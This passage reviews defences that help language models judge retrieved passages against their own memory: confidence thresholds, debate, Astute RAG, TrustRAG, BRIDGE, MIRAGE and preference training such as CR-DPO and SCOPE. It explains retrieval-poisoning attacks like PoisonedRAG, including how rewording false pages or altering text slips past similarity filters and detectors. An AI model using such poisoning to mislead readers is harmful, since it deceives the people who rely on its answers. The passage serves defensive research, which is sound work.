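GPT-4o mini's ceiling on false passages is its closed-book accuracy of 59%. Several methods came close to it but lost up to 14 points on true passages. Explicit reasoning beats ordinary RAG only if more than about 13% of passages are false, and the confidence threshold only if more than 22% are. The implicit version beats ordinary RAG once more than about 5% are false, because it loses so little accuracy on true passages. It also takes one call to the model instead of three.

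When the passages were true, explicit reasoning lost the most accuracy on FreshQA, where it scored 82.7% against 96.3% for ordinary RAG. It lost between 3 and 8 points on the other datasets. Outdated memory is a likely reason for the larger loss, since some FreshQA answers had changed, although FreshQA also includes more complex questions.

For Llama-3-8B, the ranking was reversed. The confidence threshold averaged 58.7%, implicit reasoning 55.7%, explicit reasoning 53.5% and ordinary RAG 51.0%. On the trivia questions with false passages, Llama scored 64.6% with the threshold but only 34.0% with explicit reasoning. So Llama's confidence was a usable signal of whether its own answer was right, but the model failed to use that signal once it began to discuss the passage. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, and the Daley answer fits that explanation. They later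 trained Llama to reason better about its confidence. For Llama too, the threshold reduced accuracy on true passages, from 91.8% to 74.1%.

### How high the threshold should be

A simple calculation, separate from these papers, gives the right threshold under ideal conditions. Let *p* be the chance that the model's memory is right on a particular question, and let *q* again be the share of passages that are misleading. If the two sources make errors independently, only memory is right with probability *p·q*, and only the passage is right with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Keeping the remembered answer is the better choice when

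*p·q* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *q*

If half of the passages mislead, the threshold should be 0.5, the default that Huang and colleagues used. It should be 0.9 if one in ten misleads, and 0.99 if one in a hundred does. A threshold chosen on an evenly mixed test set will make a model reject far too many true passages in ordinary use.

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With calibrated confidence and evenly mixed passages, 0.5 would be the best threshold on every set. But when Huang and colleagues varied the threshold for GPT-4o mini, the best value differed across sets. They also point out that better calibration would not be enough. A model that answers half of the questions correctly and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold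 can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The measure of that separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Across the six sets, GPT-4o mini scored between 76% and 87% for closed-book answers and between 43% and 62% for answers based on a passage. A model can copy a false statement as confidently as a true one, so its probabilities are little help in judging whether the passage is true. In practice, comparing the two confidences relies almost entirely on the model's confidence in its memory.

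### Debating the passage

*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, June 2025) adds a separate judgment of the passage. Its method, Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability (SR-DCR), uses three copies of the same model. A defender reads the passage and argues for the answer it gives. A critic, which sees the question but not the passage, argues for the closed-book answer and claims that the passage is misleading or made up. They debate for up to six rounds. After each round, a judge rules on whether the passage is reasonable, and the ruling it settles on is the final verdict.

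The system then combines the verdict with the model's closed-book confidence:

- If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the passage's answer.
- If the judge rejects it and closed-book confidence is at least 0.90, the system gives the remembered answer.
- If the judge rejects it and confidence is lower, the system abstains.

With the invented confidence of 0.8, SR-DCR would answer the Daley question with Philadelphia if the judge accepted the passage and abstain if the judge rejected it. The simple threshold of 0.5 returned Chicago. SR-DCR is one of the few methods that can abstain when the passage looks false and the model's memory is weak.

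Zhou and colleagues tested SR-DCR on 600 ClashEval cases, half with true passages and half with altered ones. They compared it with an ordinary prompt that contained the passage and four worked examples. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives the share of altered passages above which SR-DCR would be more accurate than that prompt.

| Model | True passages: ordinary → SR-DCR | Altered passages: ordinary → SR-DCR | Share needed for a gain |
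|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% → 95.7% | 9.0% → 29.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% → 94.7% | 42.3% → 54.5% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% → 95.3% | 16.3% → 49.9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% → 91.0% | 43.0% → 47.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 28.4% | 17% |

SR-DCR improved four of the five models by 4 to 15 points on the even mixture but made Claude Sonnet 3.7 slightly worse. Claude did better with a simpler debate, in which three copies of the model all read the passage, compared answers and voted. If only one passage in ten were altered, none of the five models would gain from SR-DCR.

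Those figures measure only accuracy, and a system that abstains can be more useful than one that gives a wrong answer. But the paper gives no abstention rate, and its scores may exclude abstentions. Each degree of alteration had 60 questions, yet some of the SR-DCR scores are impossible with 60 questions. GPT-4o's 47.46% on the smallest alterations matches 28 out of 59, and one of Claude Haiku's scores matches 30 out of 54. Excluding abstentions would explain these scores, and might partly explain how GPT-4o scored 54.5% on altered passages when relying on memory alone would have given 50.0%.

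In a more conventional version of the debate, with two debaters and a judge, the outcome also depended on the number of rounds. Judges favoured memory at first but moved towards the passage as its defender kept arguing. GPT-4o scored 70% on true passages and 57.3% on altered ones after one round, and 96% and 45.3% after five. Accuracy fell most on passages with small alterations, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 dropped from 46.7% after one round to 3.3% after five.

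Zhou and colleagues describe the added overhead as minimal, but the debate is slow. Five rounds on all 600 questions took about seven hours, or about 42 seconds per question, with a local Llama model on three high-end graphics processors. That delay may be acceptable for a question about a drug dose but not for most web searches.

### Does high confidence mean that a model knows?

Zhou and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.90 because it seemed to identify facts the models knew. They asked each question 32 times without a passage and called a fact highly known if at least 85% of the answers were right. In all five models, more than 88% of the answers at or above the threshold were about highly known facts. For Claude, whose token probabilities are not available, they measured confidence by how often 16 repeated answers agreed with the first.

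But a model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions after an unrelated introduction, either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test, the weaker of whom only needs to pass. The model now answered some of the questions wrongly, and the researchers measured how certain it was of those wrong answers.

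Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Further training as an assistant made the errors more confident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The same questions produced confident errors after both introductions far more often than chance would explain, so a second attempt with a different prompt would not catch them all.

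These are shares of the errors, which were a small minority of the answers, and Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that would cause errors. They tested open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and none of the prompts included a retrieved passage. But the finding matters for any system that generates its closed-book answer during a conversation, because the user's earlier messages could lead the model to give a confident wrong answer to a question it otherwise reliably answers correctly. The system would then use that answer to reject an accurate page. Asking the question in a fresh prompt would reduce that risk.

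Self-guided reasoning uses the confidence that a model expresses in words. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) examined this kind of confidence in eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The study used 200 questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

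Six of the eight models were slightly more likely to follow the document when they rated their confidence lower, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.23. The correlation was close to zero for both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures understate the link because they include prompts that told the model to answer only from the document. For those prompts, the rating measured confidence in the document instead. When they were excluded, the correlation on obscure questions was −0.73 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for Claude.

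A confidence rating that predicts which source a model will choose does not necessarily predict which source is right. On obscure questions, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with whether the model had answered correctly before it saw the document, so they explained about 2% of the variation. Models also gave higher ratings to questions about famous subjects, and for several models, the subject's fame predicted confidence better than whether the model knew the particular fact. Gemini gave a rating of 5 in 91% of cases, so a rule for choosing between sources could make little use of its ratings.

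The written reasoning was even less informative. When a model followed the document under one instruction and rejected it under another, its two explanations were almost as similar as when it had made the same choice twice. For example, Claude recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was an amateur astronomer who had helped discover a comet and who taught guitar, and its confidence was 4 both times, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its decision. One researcher ran this study on a small set of questions, and the models gave their ratings after discussing the document, so the ratings may partly reflect a choice they were already making. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a sensible-looking comparison as evidence that the model weighed its sources properly.

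### What guessing does to a threshold

A model with no memory of a fact should decline to give a closed-book answer, so that no guess competes with the passage. Many models guess instead, and a model can do so often even if it recalls many facts. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the AA-Omniscience recall test. But Astra guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the firm had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

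How often a model guesses affects how well a defence works. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, one guesses as often as Astra and gives about 18 wrong answers, while the other guesses as often as Argon and gives about one. Suppose also that one passage in ten is misleading, and that the system keeps the closed-book answer whenever the model gives one. Each model then answers about 7 questions correctly despite a false passage. The frequent guesser also rejects about 16 true passages that would have corrected it, so it does worse than ordinary RAG. The other model rejects only about one such passage and hardly needs a threshold.

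The model that guesses often needs a confidence threshold to separate its guesses from its knowledge. If a fifth of its guesses still passed, as a fifth of the errors did for Mistral's assistant version, it would reject about 3 true passages, fewer than the 7 false ones it resists. But if only one passage in a hundred were misleading, it would resist less than one false passage and still reject 3 or 4 true ones. A higher threshold would stop more guesses but also discard correct memories, since Simhi and colleagues found that models give many right answers with low certainty.

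The guessing rate does not measure how confident the guesses are. If Astra gives its guesses low probabilities, a threshold could remove most of them. The test also allows models to decline, whereas a defence that demands a closed-book answer to every question would probably make even Argon guess more. Letting the model reply "I don't know" at the first step is a simple precaution, because the system can then treat the question as one with no remembered answer to compare with the passage.

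## Astute RAG and TrustRAG: writing memory out and checking passages against it

A closed-book answer such as "Chicago" gives a system little besides a probability to compare with a retrieved page. Some defences therefore have the model write out what it remembers as a short passage, then compare that passage with the retrieved ones. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, developed at Google. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a filter that first removes suspiciously similar passages. Neither method needs training or token probabilities, so both work with commercial models that return only text.

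The question "How many seasons of the television drama *The O.C.* are there?" can illustrate both methods. The right answer is four. Suppose a search returns three passages. The first two, from a test case for TrustRAG, falsely give the number as five. The third, made up for this example, correctly reports that the show ended with its fourth season in 2007.

### Memory as one more passage

Astute RAG would handle the question in four steps:

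1. Before seeing the search results, the model writes a passage from memory, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure. Here it writes that the show ran for four seasons.
2. The system adds this passage to the other three and labels each one as the model's own memory or external retrieval.
3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones. The two false passages form one group, and the true passage and the model's own form another.
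4. The model proposes an answer for each group, gives each a confidence score and picks one.

Each group has two passages, so a vote would end in a tie. The model is also supposed to consider other factors, including whether memory and an outside page agree, which favours the answer four. No formula combines these factors, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs them. Without the third passage, only memory would support four, and two pages would contradict it.

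By default, the last two steps share a prompt, so each question takes two calls to the model instead of one. Repeating the grouping step improves accuracy slightly, with smaller gains each time.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,042 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. They planted no false text, and about 70% of the passages did not contain the right answer.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
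|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

For 19.2% of the questions, Claude was right either with the passages or without them, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, far more than the 14% in the opening section's example, so a defence that uses memory could correct many errors. The share is high partly because of the choice of questions. Claude did better without retrieval on the two sets of general questions, but better with retrieval on biomedical and obscure subjects. Many of the errors with retrieval probably also came from irrelevant text rather than false text.

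Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts, which accounts for about five of the six points that Claude gained. The grouping seems to matter more than the memory passage. When the researchers added a memory passage to the retrieved ones without grouping them, Claude scored 53.6%, below ordinary RAG. Removing the source labels lowered Gemini's score by only 0.6 points. A simpler method, letting the model choose whether to answer with or without retrieval, scored 58.1% with Claude and, with Mistral Nemo, almost matched Astute RAG.

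Wang and colleagues also tested a worst case by giving Claude five unhelpful passages for each question in another set. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the closed-book answers, while Astute RAG came close to them. This tested how well each method ignores useless text. The tests of TrustRAG show that five passages supporting the same false answer are harder to resist.

### Removing near-copies first

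TrustRAG would first convert each passage about *The O.C.* into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The standard K-means algorithm would then sort the passages into two groups. The two false passages would be in the same group, and because they also share much of their wording, TrustRAG would discard them.

The model then writes up to 50 words from memory, or can again answer "I don't know". A second prompt tells it to combine this text with the remaining passage and leave out anything irrelevant, conflicting or manipulative. A final prompt warns that the external information may be untrustworthy and asks for the best answer, which is four.

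The filter relies on similarity between false texts, since attackers often generate several from one prompt to match one question. A lone false passage has no near-copy, so the filter is designed to leave it for the memory check. In one test case, a false passage claimed that the San Jose Sharks play ice hockey at a football stadium. The model rejected it because its own memory and a retrieved page both named the right arena.

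In the original *O.C.* case, none of the true passages answered the question. One was about a comedy sketch and two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient has the same abbreviation. After the filter removed the false passages, the answer came entirely from memory.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues used several attacks, including PoisonedRAG, in which a language model writes pages that support a false answer chosen by the attacker. The table gives GPT-4o's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Each cell shows accuracy, with the attack success rate in brackets. The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

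| False pages added | Share of retrieved passages that were false | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% (48%) | 78% (22%) | 84% (6%) |
| 3 | 59% | 31% (69%) | 74% (25%) | 81% (3%) |
| 5 | 99% | 8% (92%) | 66% (35%) | 81% (3%) |

In the last row, the filter removed nearly every false passage, which left the model to answer from memory. But GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy on these questions was only 64%, 17 points below its score with TrustRAG. The other two models also scored higher with TrustRAG than closed-book, by 18 and 29 points. Writing out what they knew probably helped the models combine facts, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the expected words. Part of TrustRAG's advantage therefore doesn't come from judging passages.

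The tests on the other two sets of questions are less severe than they appear. When the researchers added five false pages, which they call a poisoning rate of 100%, only 48% of the retrieved passages in one set and 36% in the other were false. The comparison with Astute RAG also appears to contain a copying error, because all eleven of Llama's scores with Astute RAG on one set are identical to its scores with a different defence on HotpotQA.

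Tests with parts of TrustRAG removed show that it relies mostly on memory against a single false page and mostly on similarity clustering against several. With Llama 3.1 8B on Google search questions, the full system had an attack success rate of 9% against one false page and 2% against five. Without the memory passage, the rates were 34% and 3%. Without the clustering, they were 18% and 39%.

In one comparison, TrustRAG and Astute RAG each took three calls to the model. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, and Astute RAG took slightly less time than TrustRAG. On the human errors in RedditQA, TrustRAG raised Llama's accuracy from 27.3% to 72.2% and cut the attack success rate from 43.8% to 11.9%.

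The filter also discards true passages. When no false pages had been added, it removed 15% to 29% of the passages, depending on the set, although this did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy. The loss could matter more for breaking news. Many sites print the same agency report almost word for word, so the filter might delete accurate early reports of an event like Maduro's capture.

RAGDefender, the system presented in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), relies on similarity alone and makes no extra calls to the model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it uses a clustering method other than K-means, which works poorly on groups of uneven size and shape. When false passages outnumbered true ones by four to one, RAGDefender reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 89% to 2%. But it assumes the search has found at least one true passage, whereas TrustRAG can fall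 back on the model's memory when there is none.

### Choosing a source from the question

In *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (May 2025), Dai, Hu and colleagues add an earlier step. Their system, BRIDGE, first looks only at the question and divides 100% between retrieval and memory. It might give memory 80% for a question about an old television series, and retrieval 80% for one about the processor in a new phone. It then splits a set of follow-up questions between a search engine and the model's memory in those proportions. Finally, it measures how similar the resulting texts are and uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to use both sources, use only memory, use only the retrieved text, or decline to answer.

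The researchers built a multiple-choice test that covers all four situations. With Qwen 72B, ordinary RAG chose the right option for 63.2% of the questions, Astute RAG for 66.3%, TrustRAG for 66.4% and BRIDGE for 85.5%. Much of the gap comes from the 28% of questions that neither source could answer, where the right option was "I don't know". Astute RAG and TrustRAG chose that option for less than 4% of all questions, while BRIDGE chose it for 62% of the unanswerable ones.

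The initial division of weight matters most when memory is outdated or empty. Without it, BRIDGE's accuracy on such questions fell from 90.9% to 7.8%. This supports treating changeable facts differently from fixed ones, but the test may exaggerate the benefit, because Dai and colleagues trained the component that divides the weight using questions from the same collection as the test. The older facts came from Google searches and the newer ones from Wikipedia tables and database entries, so the component may partly have learned to recognise where a question came from. A version that looked up similar examples instead of being trained scored 54.6% on the questions where memory was outdated or empty.

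BRIDGE is also the most expensive of these methods, with at least five calls to the model per question and an average of 5.9.

### Long answers under polluted retrieval

These tests mostly use questions with one short answer. A long answer, such as a biography, may contain dozens of claims, and a false page corrupts only a few of them. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues tested defences on long answers in *MIRAGE* in July 2026.

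Their own system, also called MIRAGE, treats each sentence in 20 retrieved passages as a claim. A small separate model judges whether claims from different passages support or contradict each other. The system also looks for evidence against the eight highest-ranked claims, then drops claims that conflict with the rest. If the remaining claims come from at least two websites, and no more than 98% of the links between them are contradictions, the main model writes its answer from those claims alone. Otherwise it receives no retrieved text and answers from memory.

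MIRAGE therefore evaluates pages by how well they agree with each other and uses memory only as a fallback, never to check a page. It needs one call to the main model and many quick comparisons by the small one.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini create false passages by introducing errors into real ones, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. They scored each answer on how many of its claims were true and how many true claims it included. These are GPT-4o mini's average scores out of 100 on four sets of questions. The researchers compared the rival defences only on polluted retrieval.

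| Method | All passages true | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| TrustRAG | – | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| BRIDGE | – | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| Astute RAG | – | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 87.6 | 83.4 | 78.0 |

Astute RAG did much better than ordinary RAG, but worse than no retrieval, even when half of the passages were true. TrustRAG gave no protection when every passage was false. Its filter probably found few near-copies because each false passage was a rewrite of a different page, and 50 words of memory are too few to check a long answer.

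MIRAGE used the retrieved text for 87.2% of questions when all of it was true, 48.6% when half was false, and none when all was false. In the last case it answered from memory, and Eletter and colleagues point out that its small lead over the method with no retrieval does not come from using evidence. MIRAGE's fallback prompt tells the model to avoid speculation and be open about uncertainty, which the ordinary closed-book prompt does not do.

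Its perfect record of blocking false retrieval may also be partly due to the test. The blocking relied mainly on the rule about two websites, since removing that rule lowered the score on entirely false passages from 78.0 to 57.3. MIRAGE groups all passages without a web address under one "unknown" source, and the prompt for creating false passages banned web addresses. If the rewritten passages lost their addresses, the rule would have blocked them regardless of their content.

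### When the written memory is wrong

A passage that a model writes from memory may be made up. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that Zachary Levi plays Dave in the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* films, but the actor is Jason Lee. Such a passage can be as fluent as a real page, and a system that checks retrieved passages against it could reject a correct one.

The option to write "I don't know" reduces this risk but does not remove it. With a limit of one passage per question, Claude wrote 0.69 passages on average, so it declined about 31% of the time. Its closed-book accuracy was 54.5%, so even if it had written a passage for every question it could answer, about a fifth of its passages would have lacked the right answer. BRIDGE's main test does not measure this problem, because the researchers supplied the memory passages themselves.

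Wang and colleagues reply that retrieved pages can correct a passage the model invented. In one example, four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model gave that answer 95% confidence and its own answer 25%. The accuracy gains they report also already include any harm from invented passages. But false pages can overrule a correct memory in the same way. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate against Astute RAG rose from 22% with one false page to 35% with five.

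A model's memory may also be of little help. Zhou, Lee and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.8% without retrieval on RAMDocs, a benchmark from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). It scored 32.6% with ordinary RAG, 31.8% with Astute RAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG. RAMDocs builds on questions about names that several people or things share, so picking the single most reliable group of passages can mean dropping others that are also correct.

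Outdated memory causes a different problem. Suppose a revival had added a fifth season to *The O.C.* after the model's cutoff. The two passages that give five seasons would now be right, and the third would be out of date. Astute RAG would again find two passages on each side, because the one written from memory would agree with the outdated one. TrustRAG might delete both new passages because they are alike, and then confirm the old number from memory.

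Results on recent news are more reassuring than this example. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 accurate evidence for 468 news questions from after October 2023. It scored 72.5% with ordinary RAG, 74.0% with Astute RAG and 78.5% with TrustRAG. This is probably because a model with no memory of an event can indicate this instead of generating an answer that conflicts with the retrieved page. A firm but outdated memory, like ChatGPT's of Maduro's presidency, is more dangerous than no memory, and an average over all news questions could hide the errors it causes.

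Agreement among passages is weak evidence of truth when most of them are false. Astute RAG and MIRAGE treat agreement as evidence for a claim, while TrustRAG's filter treats close similarity as a warning. Both approaches can work if false pages copy each other's wording and true pages agree in different words. But an attacker can vary the wording of the false pages. When Zhou, Lee and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, half of the passages were still false after filtering, up from 1%, and the attack success rate with Mistral Nemo rose from 4% to 18%.

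Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE can rate coordinated falsehoods as trustworthy. Their test introduced each error separately, so the false passages were unlikely to agree. MIRAGE could have counted the posts about the invented Cactus Gravity Protocol, which appeared on several public websites, as independent support.

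## CR-DPO and SCOPE: training a model to distrust selectively

Astute RAG, TrustRAG and similar systems leave the model unchanged and add prompts, filters and comparisons around it. Developers can instead train the model to judge retrieved text. The result depends heavily on the training examples, because a model that sees only false text in training can learn to reject true text too.

### A detector inside the model

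Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt, called Discern and Answer, in *Why So Gullible?* They started with a model that encodes each retrieved passage separately as a set of numbers, then writes an answer from all the encodings together. They added a small detector that predicts from each encoding whether the passage contains a false answer. They trained the two together, so correcting the detector's mistakes also changed the encodings the model used to write its answers.

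The false passages were like those of Longpre and colleagues, with the right answer swapped for another of the same type. These are the percentages of Google search questions that the model answered correctly:

| Share of passages altered | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

The detector recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy when every passage was genuine. With a quarter of the passages altered, it found 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the passages it flagged were in fact altered. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages, only 32% of those it flagged were altered, little better than the 25% expected from picking at random. Adding the detector's results to GPT-3.5's prompt helped, but with 35% of passages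 altered, GPT-3.5 still did worse (28.6%) than with no passages (36.8%).

The detector probably relied more on signs of clumsy editing than on what the model had learned in training. The model it was part of could answer only 14.7% of the questions unaided, and the detector judged each passage separately, so it could not compare them. One altered passage named Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret but still called his wife Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues checked a sample of the altered passages and found such mismatches in 27.5% of them.

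They therefore had language models rewrite passages so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites and tested on GPT-4's raised average accuracy by only 1.3 points on the search questions, but by 5.6 points on trivia questions. The researchers concluded that a detector needs training on both swapped names and rewritten passages to handle both. An attacker could therefore get past one by altering text in a way its training did not cover. New questions were less of a problem, since a detector trained only on search questions also helped with trivia.

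### CR-DPO: preferring the better argument

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, adjusts the model's weights to increase the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the original model.

Huang and colleagues used DPO to improve Llama-3-8B's self-guided reasoning. With that reasoning, the model had recalled that Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago for 21 years but still answered Philadelphia. Their method, Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO), uses arguments that the model generates. In one example, the model's memory gives the capital of France as Paris, while a passage gives London.

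- For the preferred response, the researchers tell the model that its own answer is right and the passage is deceptive, and ask it to explain why. A suitable explanation recalls that the French president and National Assembly are in Paris and that London is the capital of the United Kingdom.
- For the rejected response, they lie to the model, telling it that the passage is right and its own answer wrong. The model then has to argue for London.

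They do the reverse when memory is wrong and the passage is right. If the model remembers 1995 as the year of the first robotic surgery and the passage gives 1985, the preferred response explains that 1995 is doubtful because the robot the model associates with the 1990s seems too advanced to have been the first.

In training, the model sees both arguments without being told which source is right. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the researchers' six sets of questions:

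| Method | True passages | False passages | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Closed-book confidence above 0.5 | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-guided reasoning, untrained | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| Self-guided reasoning after CR-DPO | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4% |

The training raised the average by 8.9 points, and the model now answered "Chicago" to the Daley question. Accuracy rose on both true and false passages, so the model had not just learned to reject passages more often. It resisted false passages about as well as the confidence threshold did, while accepting many more true ones.

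But it still scored 9.3 points below ordinary RAG on true passages, so it is the better choice only if more than about 23% of passages are false. Self-guided reasoning itself causes some of that loss, and the training only partly corrected it.

Two of the six sets, FreshQA and ClashEval, were not used in training. On these, CR-DPO improved self-guided reasoning by 7.2 and 4.6 points, an average of 5.9, compared with 10.4 on the other four. On an even mixture, it beat ordinary RAG by less, scoring 49.7% against 47.0% on FreshQA and 49.8% against 49.4% on ClashEval. With true passages, it did worse than ordinary RAG on FreshQA, where some answers change over time, scoring 70.0% against 91.3%.

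CR-DPO depended less on the style of the false text than Discern and Answer did. On RedditQA, the trained model answered 71.6% to 76.7% of questions correctly, whether the error came in a real Reddit post, a fake encyclopedia page, an anecdote or ten repetitions of the same claim. Before training, the range was 34.7% to 49.4%. This suggests the model was checking claims against its memory, although it had been trained on other questions made from Reddit posts.

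Huang and colleagues also tried simpler kinds of training. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points when the model learned to prefer the right answer without any written reasoning, and by about 5.5 when it imitated the better arguments without seeing the worse ones. Training on arguments written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, worked slightly worse than training on Llama's own. They suggest that GPT-4o's arguments cite facts Llama does not know, which teaches Llama to make things up.

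In another experiment, training Llama only to label its own answers true or false made it too distrustful of its memory. On ClashEval, it labelled 57% of its right answers as true before the training and only 12% afterwards. A rule based on these labels would then follow nearly every passage, including the false ones.

### How training on false hints backfires

Training can also make a model distrust everything it is given. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) studies this side effect and proposes a remedy called SCOPE. The paper's test has 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, science and general reasoning, each in four versions that differ only in an added hint. One question asks which pack has the lowest unit price: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The answer is the pack of 24.

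- The clean version has no hint.
- The misleading version adds that a solutions PDF marks the pack of 3.
- The correct version adds that a solutions PDF marks the pack of 24.
- The irrelevant version adds that the handout is a draft and this entry is missing.

Suppose a developer trains a model only on misleading versions of questions, always preferring the right answer to the hinted one. Because the hinted answer is always wrong, the model can do well by rejecting whatever a hint suggests. A test with only clean and misleading questions would reward this habit without revealing it.

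SCOPE uses the same two responses with all four versions of a question. The rejected response, *r*⁻, is one in which the model followed the misleading hint. The preferred response, *r*⁺, is normally the right answer the model gave without a hint. For each version *z* of the question, the DPO loss is

*L* = −log σ(β[log(π(*r*⁺|*z*)/π₀(*r*⁺|*z*)) − log(π(*r*⁻|*z*)/π₀(*r*⁻|*z*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, β is a scaling constant and σ is the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour *r*⁺ over *r*⁻ more strongly than it originally did. The total loss gives each version equal weight:

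*L*(total) = ¼[*L*(clean) + *L*(misleading) + *L*(correct) + *L*(irrelevant)]

In the correct version, the hint supports *r*⁺, so the loss penalises a model that avoids hinted answers. In the irrelevant version, the hint contains no answer to accept or reject, and the loss penalises a model that is distracted by extra text. But the loss would not penalise a model that ignored every hint, because *r*⁺ is usually an answer the model can reach without one. A test is therefore needed to show whether the model still benefits from correct hints.

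### Results with and without the matched hints

Sun and colleagues measure the harm done by misleading hints as the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the hint is added. Qwen3-4B answered 945 of the 1,000 questions correctly without the hint and got 331 of those wrong with it, a loss of 35.0%. Of the 23 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5 lost the least, at 10.5%.

The researchers then trained two small models. "Misleading only" is ordinary DPO on just the misleading version, and "imitation" trains the model to copy the preferred responses in all four versions. The warning is a form of vigilant prompting.

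| Model | Method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Misleading only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
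| Llama-3.2-3B | Warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Imitation | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Misleading only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

The side effect is clearest in Llama's results. After Llama was trained on misleading hints alone, its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. That is below the 70.9% it scored with no hint, so it was often rejecting right answers because a hint had suggested them. This training would improve Llama's overall accuracy only if more than about 71% of hints were misleading. With SCOPE, Llama resisted misleading hints equally well and scored 80.0% with correct ones, eight points above its own score without hints, so it was still using them.

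Qwen lost only 2.7 points on correct hints after the misleading-only training, so the side effect varies greatly between models. The researchers trained each model only once per method, so another run might give a somewhat different figure.

SCOPE's advantage over the warning is modest. Given the margins of error, the two did about equally well against misleading hints, and SCOPE scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with correct ones. In another test on Qwen, leaving out the correct versions lowered the score on correct hints by 1.5 points. Using random pairs of responses instead of matched ones caused a larger drop, from 80.7% to 72.7% accuracy on misleading hints.

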